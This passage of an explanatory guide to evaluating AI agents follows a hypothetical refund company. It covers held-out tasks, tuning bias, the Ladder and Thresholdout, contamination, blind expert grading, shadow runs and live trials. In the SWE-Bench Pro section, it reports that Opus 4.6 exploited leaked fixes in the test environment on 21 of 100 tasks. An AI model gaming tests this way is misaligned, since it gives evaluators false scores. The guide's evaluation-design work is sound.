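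Faisal also reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, in about seven months the best model will have a 50% chance of passing a task four times as long as the best model's current horizon. A team that takes six months to build a suite has to aim well beyond what today's models can do.

Long tasks also take a lot of skilled work to calibrate. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours. The refund company's hard tickets take only minutes, so two employees could each solve 70 tasks like the kettle refund in about 28 hours of combined work.

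METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful for their research. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, so the best designs seem close to what METR could use. There were too few judgement tasks to reliably predict how soon models will do this work well.

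### Using AI to write test tasks

Epoch AI's experience is similar. Adamczewski guesses that AI doubled the speed of his work on benchmarks, and some mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath: Open Problems used it to write the programs that check solutions. But coming up with the ideas was the bottleneck. Burnham says models weren't very good at finding suitable problems, which had to be unsolved, interesting and checkable by a program.

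The refund company can divide the work in the same way. Its staff should choose the situations, because they know which tickets cause trouble, and they should work out each reference solution themselves. A model can then write the simulated customer's replies, the order records and a first version of the grader. It can also look for loopholes, such as the one in the first draft of the kettle task. That model shouldn't be A or B, since a candidate might write tasks that suit its own way of working.

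## Keeping tasks hidden from models and developers

The refund company writes 140 hard tasks like the kettle refund. Its engineers try to fix A's trouble with gift cards by rewording A's instructions, rerunning the tasks and keeping whichever wording scores best. After enough rounds, A will do well on those tasks whether or not it has become better at refunds.

*Held-out tasks*, which neither the models nor the people tuning them have seen, guard against this and against contamination. The two problems are separate, because a team can fit its prompts, its scaffold or its choice of model to tasks that no model has trained on. The refund company's unpublished tasks are probably uncontaminated for now, but its own engineers can still tune the system to them.

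One submission to SWE-Bench Pro seems to have had both problems. According to Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, the submitter had scored 570 out of 731 and in September 2026 asked the benchmark's maker, Scale AI, not to publish the result. The submitter said that seven solutions came after earlier failures on the same tasks, and that 371 results contained traces of later public code or public tests.

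### How luck inflates the best score

Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 100 tasks, and all 20 prompts have a true success rate of 90%. Each score has a standard error of 3 points. If the scores are independent, a bell-curve approximation puts the best one an average of 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, at 95.6%. An exact calculation gives 95.2%, because scores have less room to vary upwards near 100%. On 100 new tasks, the winning prompt will average 90%.

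The bias grows slowly as the team tries more prompts. By the exact calculation, it is 6.7 points with 100 prompts and 8.2 points with 1,000. A program that writes and tests prompts automatically could try that many. Using four times as many tasks roughly halves the bias. The bias is also smaller when the prompts tend to fail on the same tasks, because their scores then rise and fall together.

Choosing the best of 20 models produces the same bias. Unequal effort does too. If engineers try 20 prompts for one candidate and only one prompt for the other, the first candidate has 20 chances to score well by luck.

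### Setting up a hidden set

A team should first write and audit all its tasks, then split them at random into a visible set and a hidden one. If it hides the newest or hardest tasks instead, every agent will score lower on the hidden set, even one that nobody has tuned to the visible tasks. Variants of the same situation should go in the same set, or the visible variants will reveal the hidden ones. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the tasks from each software project in one set for this reason. Its 731 public tasks come from 11 projects, and its 858 hidden tasks come from 12 others.

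The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes puzzle benchmarks meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, argues against drawing the public and hidden puzzles from one pool. If the two sets are similar, a developer can have a model generate and solve millions of puzzles like the public ones, then train on the solutions. The model will then do well on the hidden puzzles, but only because it has trained on similar ones. For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small games without instructions, the foundation therefore deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones, as well as harder.

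That makes sense for a test of how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. But most of the refund company's future tickets will resemble its past ones, so the company wants an agent that has practised on similar tickets. Splitting one pool also makes the visible and hidden scores comparable, which they aren't in ARC-AGI-3.

Someone outside the tuning team should hold the hidden tasks, run them and give the engineers only the total score. The same person should audit the hidden transcripts for false passes. The tasks shouldn't be stored in a shared folder that the engineers' coding assistants can read. If an engineer reads a hidden failure and changes the prompt to fix it, that task should move to the visible set. A log should record each run, the version tested and what the engineers learned from it.

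The suppliers' interfaces are harder to control, because a hosted model must receive a task to attempt it. The strictest solution is to run the model where the tasks are kept. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes how this works for ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles on coloured grids. Competitors submit their whole program, which runs without internet access on four graphics processors for at most 12 hours. This works only for models that people can download. The foundation tests hosted models on a separate set of 120 puzzles that it calls "semi-private". Chollet, Knoop and colleagues acknowledge in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that these carry some risk of leaking.

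The refund company has to send its hidden tickets and its policy to the suppliers of A and B. It can still keep the reference solutions and graders on its own machines, and can ask for contract terms that bar the suppliers from training on its data and limit how long they store it. If a hosted model plays the customer, that model's supplier also receives the facts the agent is supposed to discover, such as whether the old card's account is still open. A small model on the company's own computer could play the customer instead.

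Finally, the team runs the same version of each candidate on both sets, with the same settings, and calculates an interval for the gap between its two scores. A small gap is hard to measure. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that one solver scored 76.1% on the 120 public evaluation puzzles and 72.9% on the 120 semi-private ones. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −8 to 14 points, so the solver might have been badly overfitted to the public puzzles or not at all. Reliably detecting a five-point gap at similar scores would take nearly 1,200 tasks in each set.

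### Other sources of unseen tasks

A private set isn't the only option:

| Approach | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private set | Training on the tasks, and tuning to them if the engineers can't see them | Outsiders can't find faulty tasks, and each use wears the set out |
| Tasks newer than the model's training data | Training on the answers | A later model may have trained on them |
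| Rotating set | Training and tuning, while each batch stays hidden | Someone has to keep writing tasks, and batches may differ in difficulty |
| Tests run by a third party | A developer with a reason to inflate its score | The tasks may not resemble the buyer's work |

Tasks newer than the training data are the easiest to obtain, because they don't need to be secret. A retailer, for example, gets new support tickets every day. A model may score lower on newer tasks than on older ones just because the newer ones are harder. To check, a team can run an old model that finished training before either set of tasks existed. If that model also does worse on the newer tasks, contamination is not the explanation.

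Combining approaches makes sense when the stakes are high. A developer might run its own private set of tasks every week and have a third party run a different set before each release.

### How a hidden set wears out

A hidden set becomes less useful as people learn from its scores. The first ARC benchmark had only 100 hidden tasks, which did not change after 2019. By the end of 2024, four competitions had used them and reported about 10,000 scores to participants, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). Each score revealed a little about which methods worked on those tasks. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) lists unlimited runs by developers as one way benchmarks fail and discusses ARC as a related case.

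For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation scores entries on the semi-private puzzles during a competition and saves a second hidden set for the final ranking. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, has long split its test data in a similar way. A company with enough tasks can do the same, using one hidden set for occasional checks and another only once, just before it makes the decision.

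### The Ladder

Statisticians have also designed ways to reuse a hidden set safely. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed one for competitions in which people submit many versions of a program. It works like this:

1. Score the new version on the hidden tasks.
2. Compare its score with the best one released so far.
3. If the new version is better by more than a set margin, release its score, rounded off.
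4. Otherwise, repeat the old best score.

The engineers therefore learn nothing from small ups and downs, which are mostly luck. In one variant of the method, the margin is the standard error of the difference between the new version's score and the best version's. If there are 100 hidden tasks and exactly one of the two versions passes on seven of them, the margin is about 2.6 points. The new version must then pass at least five of those seven before anyone sees a new score.

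Blum and Hardt compared how wrong the best score on a leaderboard can become after k submissions on n hidden tasks. Leaving out constants, the results are:

ordinary leaderboard: worst-case error of at least √(k/n)

Ladder: error of at most (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), with high probability

With 100 times as many submissions, the worst-case error on an ordinary leaderboard becomes ten times as large, while the limit on the Ladder's error hardly changes. This guarantee holds even if people use each score to design their next submission, but it weakens if one person uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden tasks then has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

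To test the Ladder, Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits lists of random answers, keeps the lists that score better than 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Voting adds up the lists' small advantages on the hidden answers, but the combined list is no better than guessing on any other data. The ordinary leaderboard gave it a strongly inflated score, while the Ladder's score was only slightly too high.

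Real competitors may do much less damage. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest with 200 teams, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard because there had been little overfitting to prevent. They suggest that people who only check whether a new version clearly beats their best one are unknowingly following the Ladder.

### The reusable holdout

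Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a method called Thresholdout, which uses the visible tasks as well. The team sets a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget for how many times it can overfit. For each version:

1. Compare its visible and hidden scores.
2. If they differ by less than the threshold, report the visible score.
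3. If they differ by more, report the hidden score with some random noise added, and subtract one from the budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The method also adds noise to the threshold, so engineers can't work out the hidden scores by asking many similar questions. If a version hasn't overfitted, they learn only that its two scores are close. The number of questions they can safely ask grows exponentially with the number of hidden tasks, provided the number of overfitted versions stays below roughly the square of the number of hidden tasks.

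The researchers demonstrated the danger by generating 10,000 visible and 10,000 hidden examples with random labels, so no program could truly do better than 50%. When an analyst used the hidden examples to help choose 500 variables and then tested the resulting program on those same examples, its measured accuracy was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true 50%.

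Neither method seems to be common in AI evaluation, probably because the proofs require far more tasks than most teams have. The published bounds require more than 200,000 hidden tasks with the Ladder, and about 4.5 million with Thresholdout, to guarantee with 95% confidence that scores for 20 prompts stay within 5 points of their true values. Both methods work with far fewer tasks in experiments, but a team that uses fewer is relying on experience instead of a proof. Both also withhold the details engineers want most, such as which tasks failed. Neither helps with contamination, because a model that has memorised the hidden tasks really does score well on them.

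A small team can still use a simpler idea from Dwork and colleagues: use the hidden set only to answer yes-or-no questions, and stop after a fixed number of yeses. Suppose the refund company checks up to 20 times whether a new prompt beats the current one, and stops at the first yes. If each check has a 0.25% chance of a false yes, the total risk is at most 5%. This standard is demanding, because the new prompt would have to pass nine hidden tasks that the current one fails, and fail none that the current one passes.

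### What happens to scores on unseen tasks

Some of the early evidence came from new versions of old tests. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, new problems that closely matched those in GSM8k, a public test of school maths. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new problems from programming contests, found that DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on one site's problems from September 2023 onwards, which suggests that they had trained on the older ones. All these models are now long out of date.

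SWE-Bench Pro allows a more recent comparison, because 276 of its tasks come from private code that Scale AI obtained from 18 startups. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that at launch, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones. Opus 4.1 fell less, from 22.7% to 17.8%. Morph copied the private leaderboard in September 2026, and its top four entries all used the same scaffold on both sets:

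| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 (3.7 to 16.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 (−2.3 to 11.9) |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 (3.3 to 17.3) |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 (8.7 to 22.7) |

The startups' code may be harder to work with, so these gaps don't measure contamination. The 858 held-out tasks would be a better comparison because Deng and colleagues designed them to mirror the public ones, but Scale's public leaderboards don't include those results.

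Differences between the models' gaps are more informative, because all four attempted the same private tasks. GPT-5.4's score fell by 10.9 points more than Opus 4.6's, with an interval from about 1 to 21 points. GPT-5.4's training may have covered the public code better, or Opus 4.6 may be better suited to startups' code. The difference is also the most extreme of six pairwise comparisons, so it's only modest evidence. Either way, a company with private code should give more weight to the private scores.

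The conditions of a run can affect scores more than hiding the tasks does. Morph lists GPT-5 at 41.8% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, a gap of 27 points, compared with 8 points at launch. But Scale's public leaderboard mixes runs limited to 50 turns with runs limited to 250, so differences in setup probably account for much of the larger gap.

Answers can also leak through the test environment. Morph describes a March 2026 report that SWE-Bench Pro's environments contained each project's full history, including the later fix. The person who filed it found that Opus 4.6 had exploited this on 21 of 100 tasks, using the same scaffold as the runs in the table. The scaffold's maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale hasn't published which version produced each score. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI deletes the later history and blocks network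 access when it runs that older benchmark. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes altering SWE-Bench Pro's environment for the same reason.

The ARC benchmarks provide evidence of both contamination and tuning. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning used ARC's number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model had probably trained on a lot of ARC data. They believe such training also helps models on the hidden puzzles, but they can't say by how much.

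For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on the other public games. One scaffold raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The foundation has also released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, and it refuses to publish scores on the public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-maximum scores for coding agents on all 25 public games, but cautions that their performance on the hidden games remains unknown.

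### Whether hiding tasks prevents saturation

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers not to rely on private test sets alone as a long-term defence against saturation. This is sensible, but their study included only four private benchmarks, too few to show that secrecy has no effect. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the 95% interval for the saturation rate of private benchmarks would run from 15% to 85%.

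Their index also measures how close together the top scores are, not whether they are accurate. Suppose two models both handle 90% of refund tickets correctly, but one has trained on the test tasks and scores 98% on them. Hidden tasks would remove that lead and produce a tie. The index would rise, even though a buyer would have better information.

Hiding tasks also doesn't stop models from improving. In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported a best score of 3.0% on the semi-private puzzles. By February 2026, Land's solver had reached 72.9%. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger or harder test sets and regular updates, including rotating hidden subsets. A team that wants its suite to keep distinguishing between models needs these measures as well as secrecy.

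### The refund company's hidden tasks

The company splits its 140 hard tasks at random into 70 visible and 70 hidden ones. The engineers try 20 versions of A's instructions on the visible tasks but only one of B's, because B has no trouble with gift cards. An employee outside the team then runs the best version of each candidate once on the hidden tasks.

| Candidate | Visible tasks passed | Hidden tasks passed | Gap in points (95% interval) |
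|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 of 70 (60%) | 31 of 70 (44%) | 16 (−1 to 31) |
| B | 43 of 70 (61%) | 44 of 70 (63%) | −1 (−17 to 14) |

The candidates look equal on the visible tasks. On the hidden ones, B passes 17 tasks that A fails, and A passes 4 that B fails. If the candidates were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time.

Luck could explain most of A's drop. If A's true rate is 44%, the best of 20 equally good versions would score about 11 points above that on 70 tasks. The interval for A's gap just includes zero, so the company can't be sure that the tuning inflated A's score. The hidden scores are a fair comparison either way, because nobody used the hidden tasks to choose a version.

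B leads by almost 19 points on the hidden tasks. If the candidates are equally good on easier tickets, B is worth its extra 2 cents as long as more than about 0.9% of real tickets are this hard.

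## Testing on real work and in live use

B beat A by almost 19 points on the hidden tasks, but the company chose those tasks for their difficulty, and a model simulated the customers. To find out how the two compare on its real traffic, the company has to test both on real tickets. It should start with old tickets, where a mistake harms nobody, and expose live customers to the candidates only as the evidence improves.

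### Sampling past tickets

The company draws 3,000 tickets at random from a whole year, so that the sample includes the January rush of Christmas returns. Two employees sort them and judge 90, or 3%, to be as hard as the kettle refund. The 95% interval runs from 2.4% to 3.7%, well above the 0.9% at which B's lead on hard tickets would make up for its higher price.

That still assumes that A and B are equally good on ordinary tickets. To check, the company runs both on past tickets. A random 400 would include only about 12 hard ones, so it uses 300 ordinary tickets and all 90 hard ones, then weights each group by its share of real traffic:

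failure rate = 0.97 × (rate on ordinary tickets) + 0.03 × (rate on hard tickets)

| Candidate | Ordinary tickets mishandled | Hard tickets mishandled | Unweighted rate | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 300 | 45 of 90 | 12.3% | 2.5% |
| B | 3 of 300 | 30 of 90 | 8.5% | 2.0% |

The weighted gap of half a point is worth 6 cents a ticket, three times the difference in price. But the interval for the gap runs from B being 1.1 points worse than A to 2.1 points better. About 93% of the variance comes from the ordinary tickets, because they make up almost all the traffic and each candidate failed only three of them. More hard tickets would show where A goes wrong but would hardly help the company decide which to buy.

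The sample should include more rare cases when mistakes on them cost more. The most efficient split gives each group a share proportional to its frequency times the standard deviation of its cost per ticket. If every mistake costs $12, about 87% of the sample should be ordinary tickets, but that share falls to about 28% if a mistake on a hard ticket costs $200.

Old tickets are messier than tasks written for a test. OpenAI traces some of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro to its source material. People had worked out the original code changes in long discussions, so the written descriptions, final code and tests didn't always match. A refund ticket has the same problem if an employee phoned the customer and never wrote down the answer. Dropping such tickets leaves a sample that is easier than real traffic, so the company should fill in the gaps where it can and count the tickets it drops. It also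 shouldn't treat the employee's decision as the correct answer, because employees make mistakes.

Grading 780 outcomes at five minutes each takes 65 hours. B pays for itself at a lead of 0.17 points, so the company could stop here if the whole interval for B's lead were above that. It could also stop if a candidate's work on an old ticket ruled that candidate out.

### Blind grading by experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's large benchmark of professional work. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on their own work. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked work by models and by people without being told which was which.

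Each comparison took over an hour to grade, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer and each expert misses it equally often, 71% agreement means that each expert is right about 82% of the time. A candidate that should win 60% of comparisons will then win only about 56%, and detecting that smaller lead takes more than twice as many comparisons.

Removing the names may not hide which model did the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. The refund company can ask its graders to guess which candidate handled each ticket. If they are right much more than half the time, the grading isn't blind.

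Graders should also see some human work without knowing it is human, because experts reject plenty of that too. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, reviewed 296 code changes by five models, 265 of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Human changes that the projects had accepted years earlier were mixed in, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those.

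METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted acceptance rates averaged 24 points below their test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. The 68% human baseline comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could be from about 54% to 80%. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty.

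The maintainers also found differences that the tests had missed. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were nearly tied, with 60, 61 and 63 changes that passed the tests. But the maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially worse than the Anthropic models' code, for instance because it didn't follow a project's standards. A company that has to maintain the code for years would care about that difference.

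These models are now more than a year old. Each had one attempt with no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. Passing the tests was a poor predictor of whether a maintainer would accept the work, but the study didn't measure how often today's models would pass review.

### What tests on real work have found

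The same model can score nearly perfectly on a standard suite and fail most paid projects. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 led SWE-bench Verified in June 2026 with 95.0%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the model completed 15.8% of Remote Labor Index projects to a professional standard.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of how much freelance work AI can automate. The test has 240 projects, which represent more than 6,000 hours of work in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). The projects came from 358 freelancers (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). People compare the AI's work on each project with a professional's, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects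 on which the AI did at least as well.

SWE-bench and the Remote Labor Index cover different work, so the difference between 95% and 15.8% doesn't measure how much SWE-bench overstates a model's ability. But a studio that wanted an agent to animate videos would have learned almost nothing from the 95%. The Remote Labor Index also separates some of the leading models. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Fable 5's lead over both is too large to be mostly luck, but the other two are only five projects apart.

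GDPval scores are much higher. When GDPval launched in 2025, experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83% for GPT-5.4. Scores may be higher partly because GDPval's instructions include everything a model needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context.

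A model with a high score can also save little time. GPT-5 finished its GDPval tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts. But if an expert had to review each result and redo any that fell short of a professional's work, the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast. The review alone took an average of 109 minutes.

Some evaluators now test models on a single organisation's work. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to get AI to do his job, including writing a publishable article from a dataset, and it failed every task. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported results on a larger set of the staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65% of the marks. The two results are not directly comparable, because the tasks were different and the later test gave partial credit.

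CRUX, a research collaboration, takes a similar approach. As Epoch AI describes it, the group studies AI in real settings where nobody can fully define success in advance or grade it automatically, and it collects one-off experiments like Ho's. A close look at one real job can reveal problems that nobody would have thought to include in a suite. But one attempt at one job isn't enough to rank two similar candidates, so this method is more useful for deciding what to test than for choosing between A and B.

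GDPval is the closest of these tests to saturation. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave no GDPval score, though there could be reasons other than saturation. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* leaves its own version of GDPval out of its main index but hasn't moved it to its list of legacy tests. Patwardhan and colleagues planned for saturation by letting graders replace the human baseline with a stronger model once models nearly always beat the professionals.

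The Remote Labor Index has far more room left for improvement, but its best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months, partly because of better scaffolds. Scores on newer tests start low again. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test in November that covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12%.

### Shadow runs

In a *shadow run*, a candidate works on live cases but nobody uses its output. The refund company's staff answer customers as usual, while A and B receive copies of the tickets and propose refunds. Each candidate can read the order records, but its refund tool only logs the request. Otherwise, a candidate might pay a customer whom an employee had already paid.

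The company runs both candidates on 10,000 tickets, which costs $1,800. The candidates propose the same outcome on 9,750, so only the other 250 can show which is better. Employees review those 250 without knowing which candidate made which proposal, and find that B alone was right on 125, A alone on 70, and neither on 55.

B therefore leads by 55 tickets in 10,000, or 0.55 percentage points, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.82. The whole interval is above the 0.17 points that would justify B's price. Reading the 250 tickets took only 21 hours. To learn how often B is wrong overall, the company would also need to check a random sample of the tickets on which the two models agree. It should include the employees' decisions in that check, to avoid holding B to a standard they don't meet.

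But a shadow run can't show how customers would react. If candidate B asks whether an old card still works, and the employee in the real conversation never asked, B gets no answer. The company can only judge each candidate's next step, given the real conversation so far. An agent that calculates refunds correctly but explains them badly could do well in a shadow run and still annoy thousands of customers once it goes live.

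Shadow runs also send live customer data to the suppliers, so the company needs the same contract terms it uses for its hidden tasks. It should set the number of tickets in advance and continue the run for at least a full week, because weekend tickets may differ from weekday ones. It should stop the run immediately if a candidate changes a real record.

### Limited release

In a *limited release*, the candidate's decisions take effect for a small share of customers. B goes first because it did better in the shadow run. For a week, an employee approves each refund before it is paid. B then handles 1% of tickets alone, about 1,000 a month, with refunds capped at $100.

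Testing in live use shows whether the real refund tool works and how customers respond to the agent. A fault that affects one ticket in 300 has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 tickets, but a fault that affects one in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance. Most of the effort goes into checking the results, since reading all 1,000 tickets takes about 83 hours. The mistakes found can later become new tasks.

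Before the release begins, the company should decide what would end it. A refund to a stranger should end it immediately. If B mishandles 2% of tickets, it should make about 20 mistakes in 1,000 tickets, and it would make more than 30 by chance only about 1% of the time. The company could therefore end the release if B makes more than 30.

A limited release isn't a fair comparison. If B starts in a quiet week or with the easiest customers, its results will look better than those of the staff who handled everyone else. A larger release can also reveal faults that didn't appear in a small one, so the company should raise B's share in steps and wait between them. Software engineers call the wait a *soak period*.

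### Regressions that Claude Code's tests missed

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse in spring 2026. Each got through for a different reason:

| Change | Dates in use | Why testing didn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Tests showed slightly lower quality, but Anthropic thought the extra speed was worth it |
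| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | A bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | April 16 to April 20 | The tests before release covered too little and showed no drop |

Users noticed the problems and began complaining in early March, but Anthropic had trouble telling these complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. At first, neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. Two unrelated changes hid the idle-session bug from its engineers. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

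During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the agent's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of them showed a 3% drop from the instruction to write less, which the same test would have revealed before release. No evaluation suite could have prevented the change to the reasoning default, because Anthropic had measured the loss of quality but misjudged how much its users would mind.

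The company had a similar problem the year before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025, even though engineers normally try changes on small groups of users first. One bug at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. More than three weeks later, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour.

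An average can hide the fact that such a fault affects some users more than others. Anthropic's system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same wrong server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. The refund company should therefore track failures by customer as well as by ticket.

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Those tests might not have caught the 2026 problems, which came from the software around the model rather than the model's servers. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to the agent's instructions more broadly, to use soak periods and gradual releases, and to have more of its staff use the public version.

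### Randomized live comparison

The refund company still doesn't know whether customers accept B's answers more readily than A's. To find out, it randomly assigns customers to A or B and counts *reopened tickets*, in which the customer writes back within two weeks because the problem isn't solved. It assigns customers instead of tickets so that someone who writes twice gets the same agent both times. Its staff handle the hard tickets themselves, because A has already done worse on those.

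Suppose A's customers reopen 6% of tickets and the company wants to be able to detect a fall to 5%. The formula it used for its suite gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.01² ≈ 8,150

The company rounds this up to 8,200 tickets per candidate. If each candidate gets 10% of the traffic, the trial takes about 25 days, plus two weeks for the last customers to write back. Running the models costs about $1,500. If A really is one percentage point worse than B, about 82 more customers will have to write again than if B had handled their tickets. Detecting a fall to 5.5% would take about 34,000 tickets per candidate.

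At the end of the live trial, customers have reopened 492 of A's tickets (6.0%) and 418 of B's (5.1%), a gap of 0.9 points (interval 0.2 to 1.6). At $3 of staff time per reopened ticket, B's lower rate saves about 2.7 cents a ticket, slightly more than the 2-cent difference in price. The saving could be as low as 0.6 cents, so this result alone wouldn't justify choosing B. The shadow run did justify it, and the live trial gives no sign that B's better decisions leave its customers worse off.

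Checking the results every morning and stopping as soon as one candidate is significantly ahead makes a false positive more likely. If two equally good candidates run for 20 equal batches and the team tests for a difference after each batch, it will see at least one "significant" result about 25% of the time. The simplest remedy is to test only once, after the planned number of tickets. A team that wants to look five times can instead require a p-value below about 1.6% at each look, a rule that the statistician Stuart Pocock published in 1977. Under either approach, the team should check for serious harm without waiting for a planned look.

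### Complaints, satisfaction and other misleading measures

Live traffic doesn't come with correct answers to check against, so teams rely on signals that may have little to do with whether the agent was right. Anthropic warns that user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems.

The number of complaints also depends on the direction of the mistakes. Suppose a strict agent underpays 1% of customers and overpays 0.2%, while a generous agent underpays 0.4% and overpays 2%. If 30% of underpaid customers complain and 1% of overpaid ones do, the strict agent gets more than twice as many complaints, even though it makes half as many mistakes.

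Satisfaction scores share this bias, because customers like getting more money than the policy allows and dislike correct refusals. Reopened tickets can also mislead, because a customer may dispute a fair decision or give up after a bad one. The company should have employees grade a random sample of each candidate's live tickets blind, and use complaints mainly to discover kinds of failure it hadn't thought of, which is how Anthropic found them useful.

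How much people use a model is another weak measure. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports on a study of 19 kinds of business department. Departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to increase their use of OpenAI's most capable models faster, with a correlation of 0.34. With so few departments, the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship. Usage also depends on price, habit and defaults. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, most users kept the lower setting, although customers were telling the company they wanted the higher one.

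### Trials with people who use AI

Some AI tools assist a worker instead of replacing one, so evaluating them means measuring how well the person does with the tool. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Tasks took them 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

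Those results are for tools from early 2025 and are weak evidence about today's. They are still a good reason not to rely on people's impressions of how much time a tool saves. The slowdown surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could already fix 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and published its results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

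METR considered the estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some wouldn't join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the trial underestimated its benefit.

A company introducing a tool can avoid some of this by choosing at random which teams get it first, so that nobody has to give up something they already use. A company choosing between two assistants doesn't need a group without AI. It can give each worker one of the two at random. Random assignment would also have let the small CORE-Bench study compare agents. Workers should submit their task lists before they learn which assistant they will get.

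### When a live trial is not acceptable

The refund company's customers wrote in to get their money back, and nobody asked whether they wanted to be part of an experiment. The company should tell them they are dealing with an AI, give them an easy way to reach a person, and pay to correct every mistake it finds. It should also decide who can read their conversations. Anthropic found in 2025 that its privacy rules slowed the search for bugs, because engineers could rarely look at exchanges that users hadn't reported. The refund company should keep such rules but ask customers in advance for permission to read their conversations.

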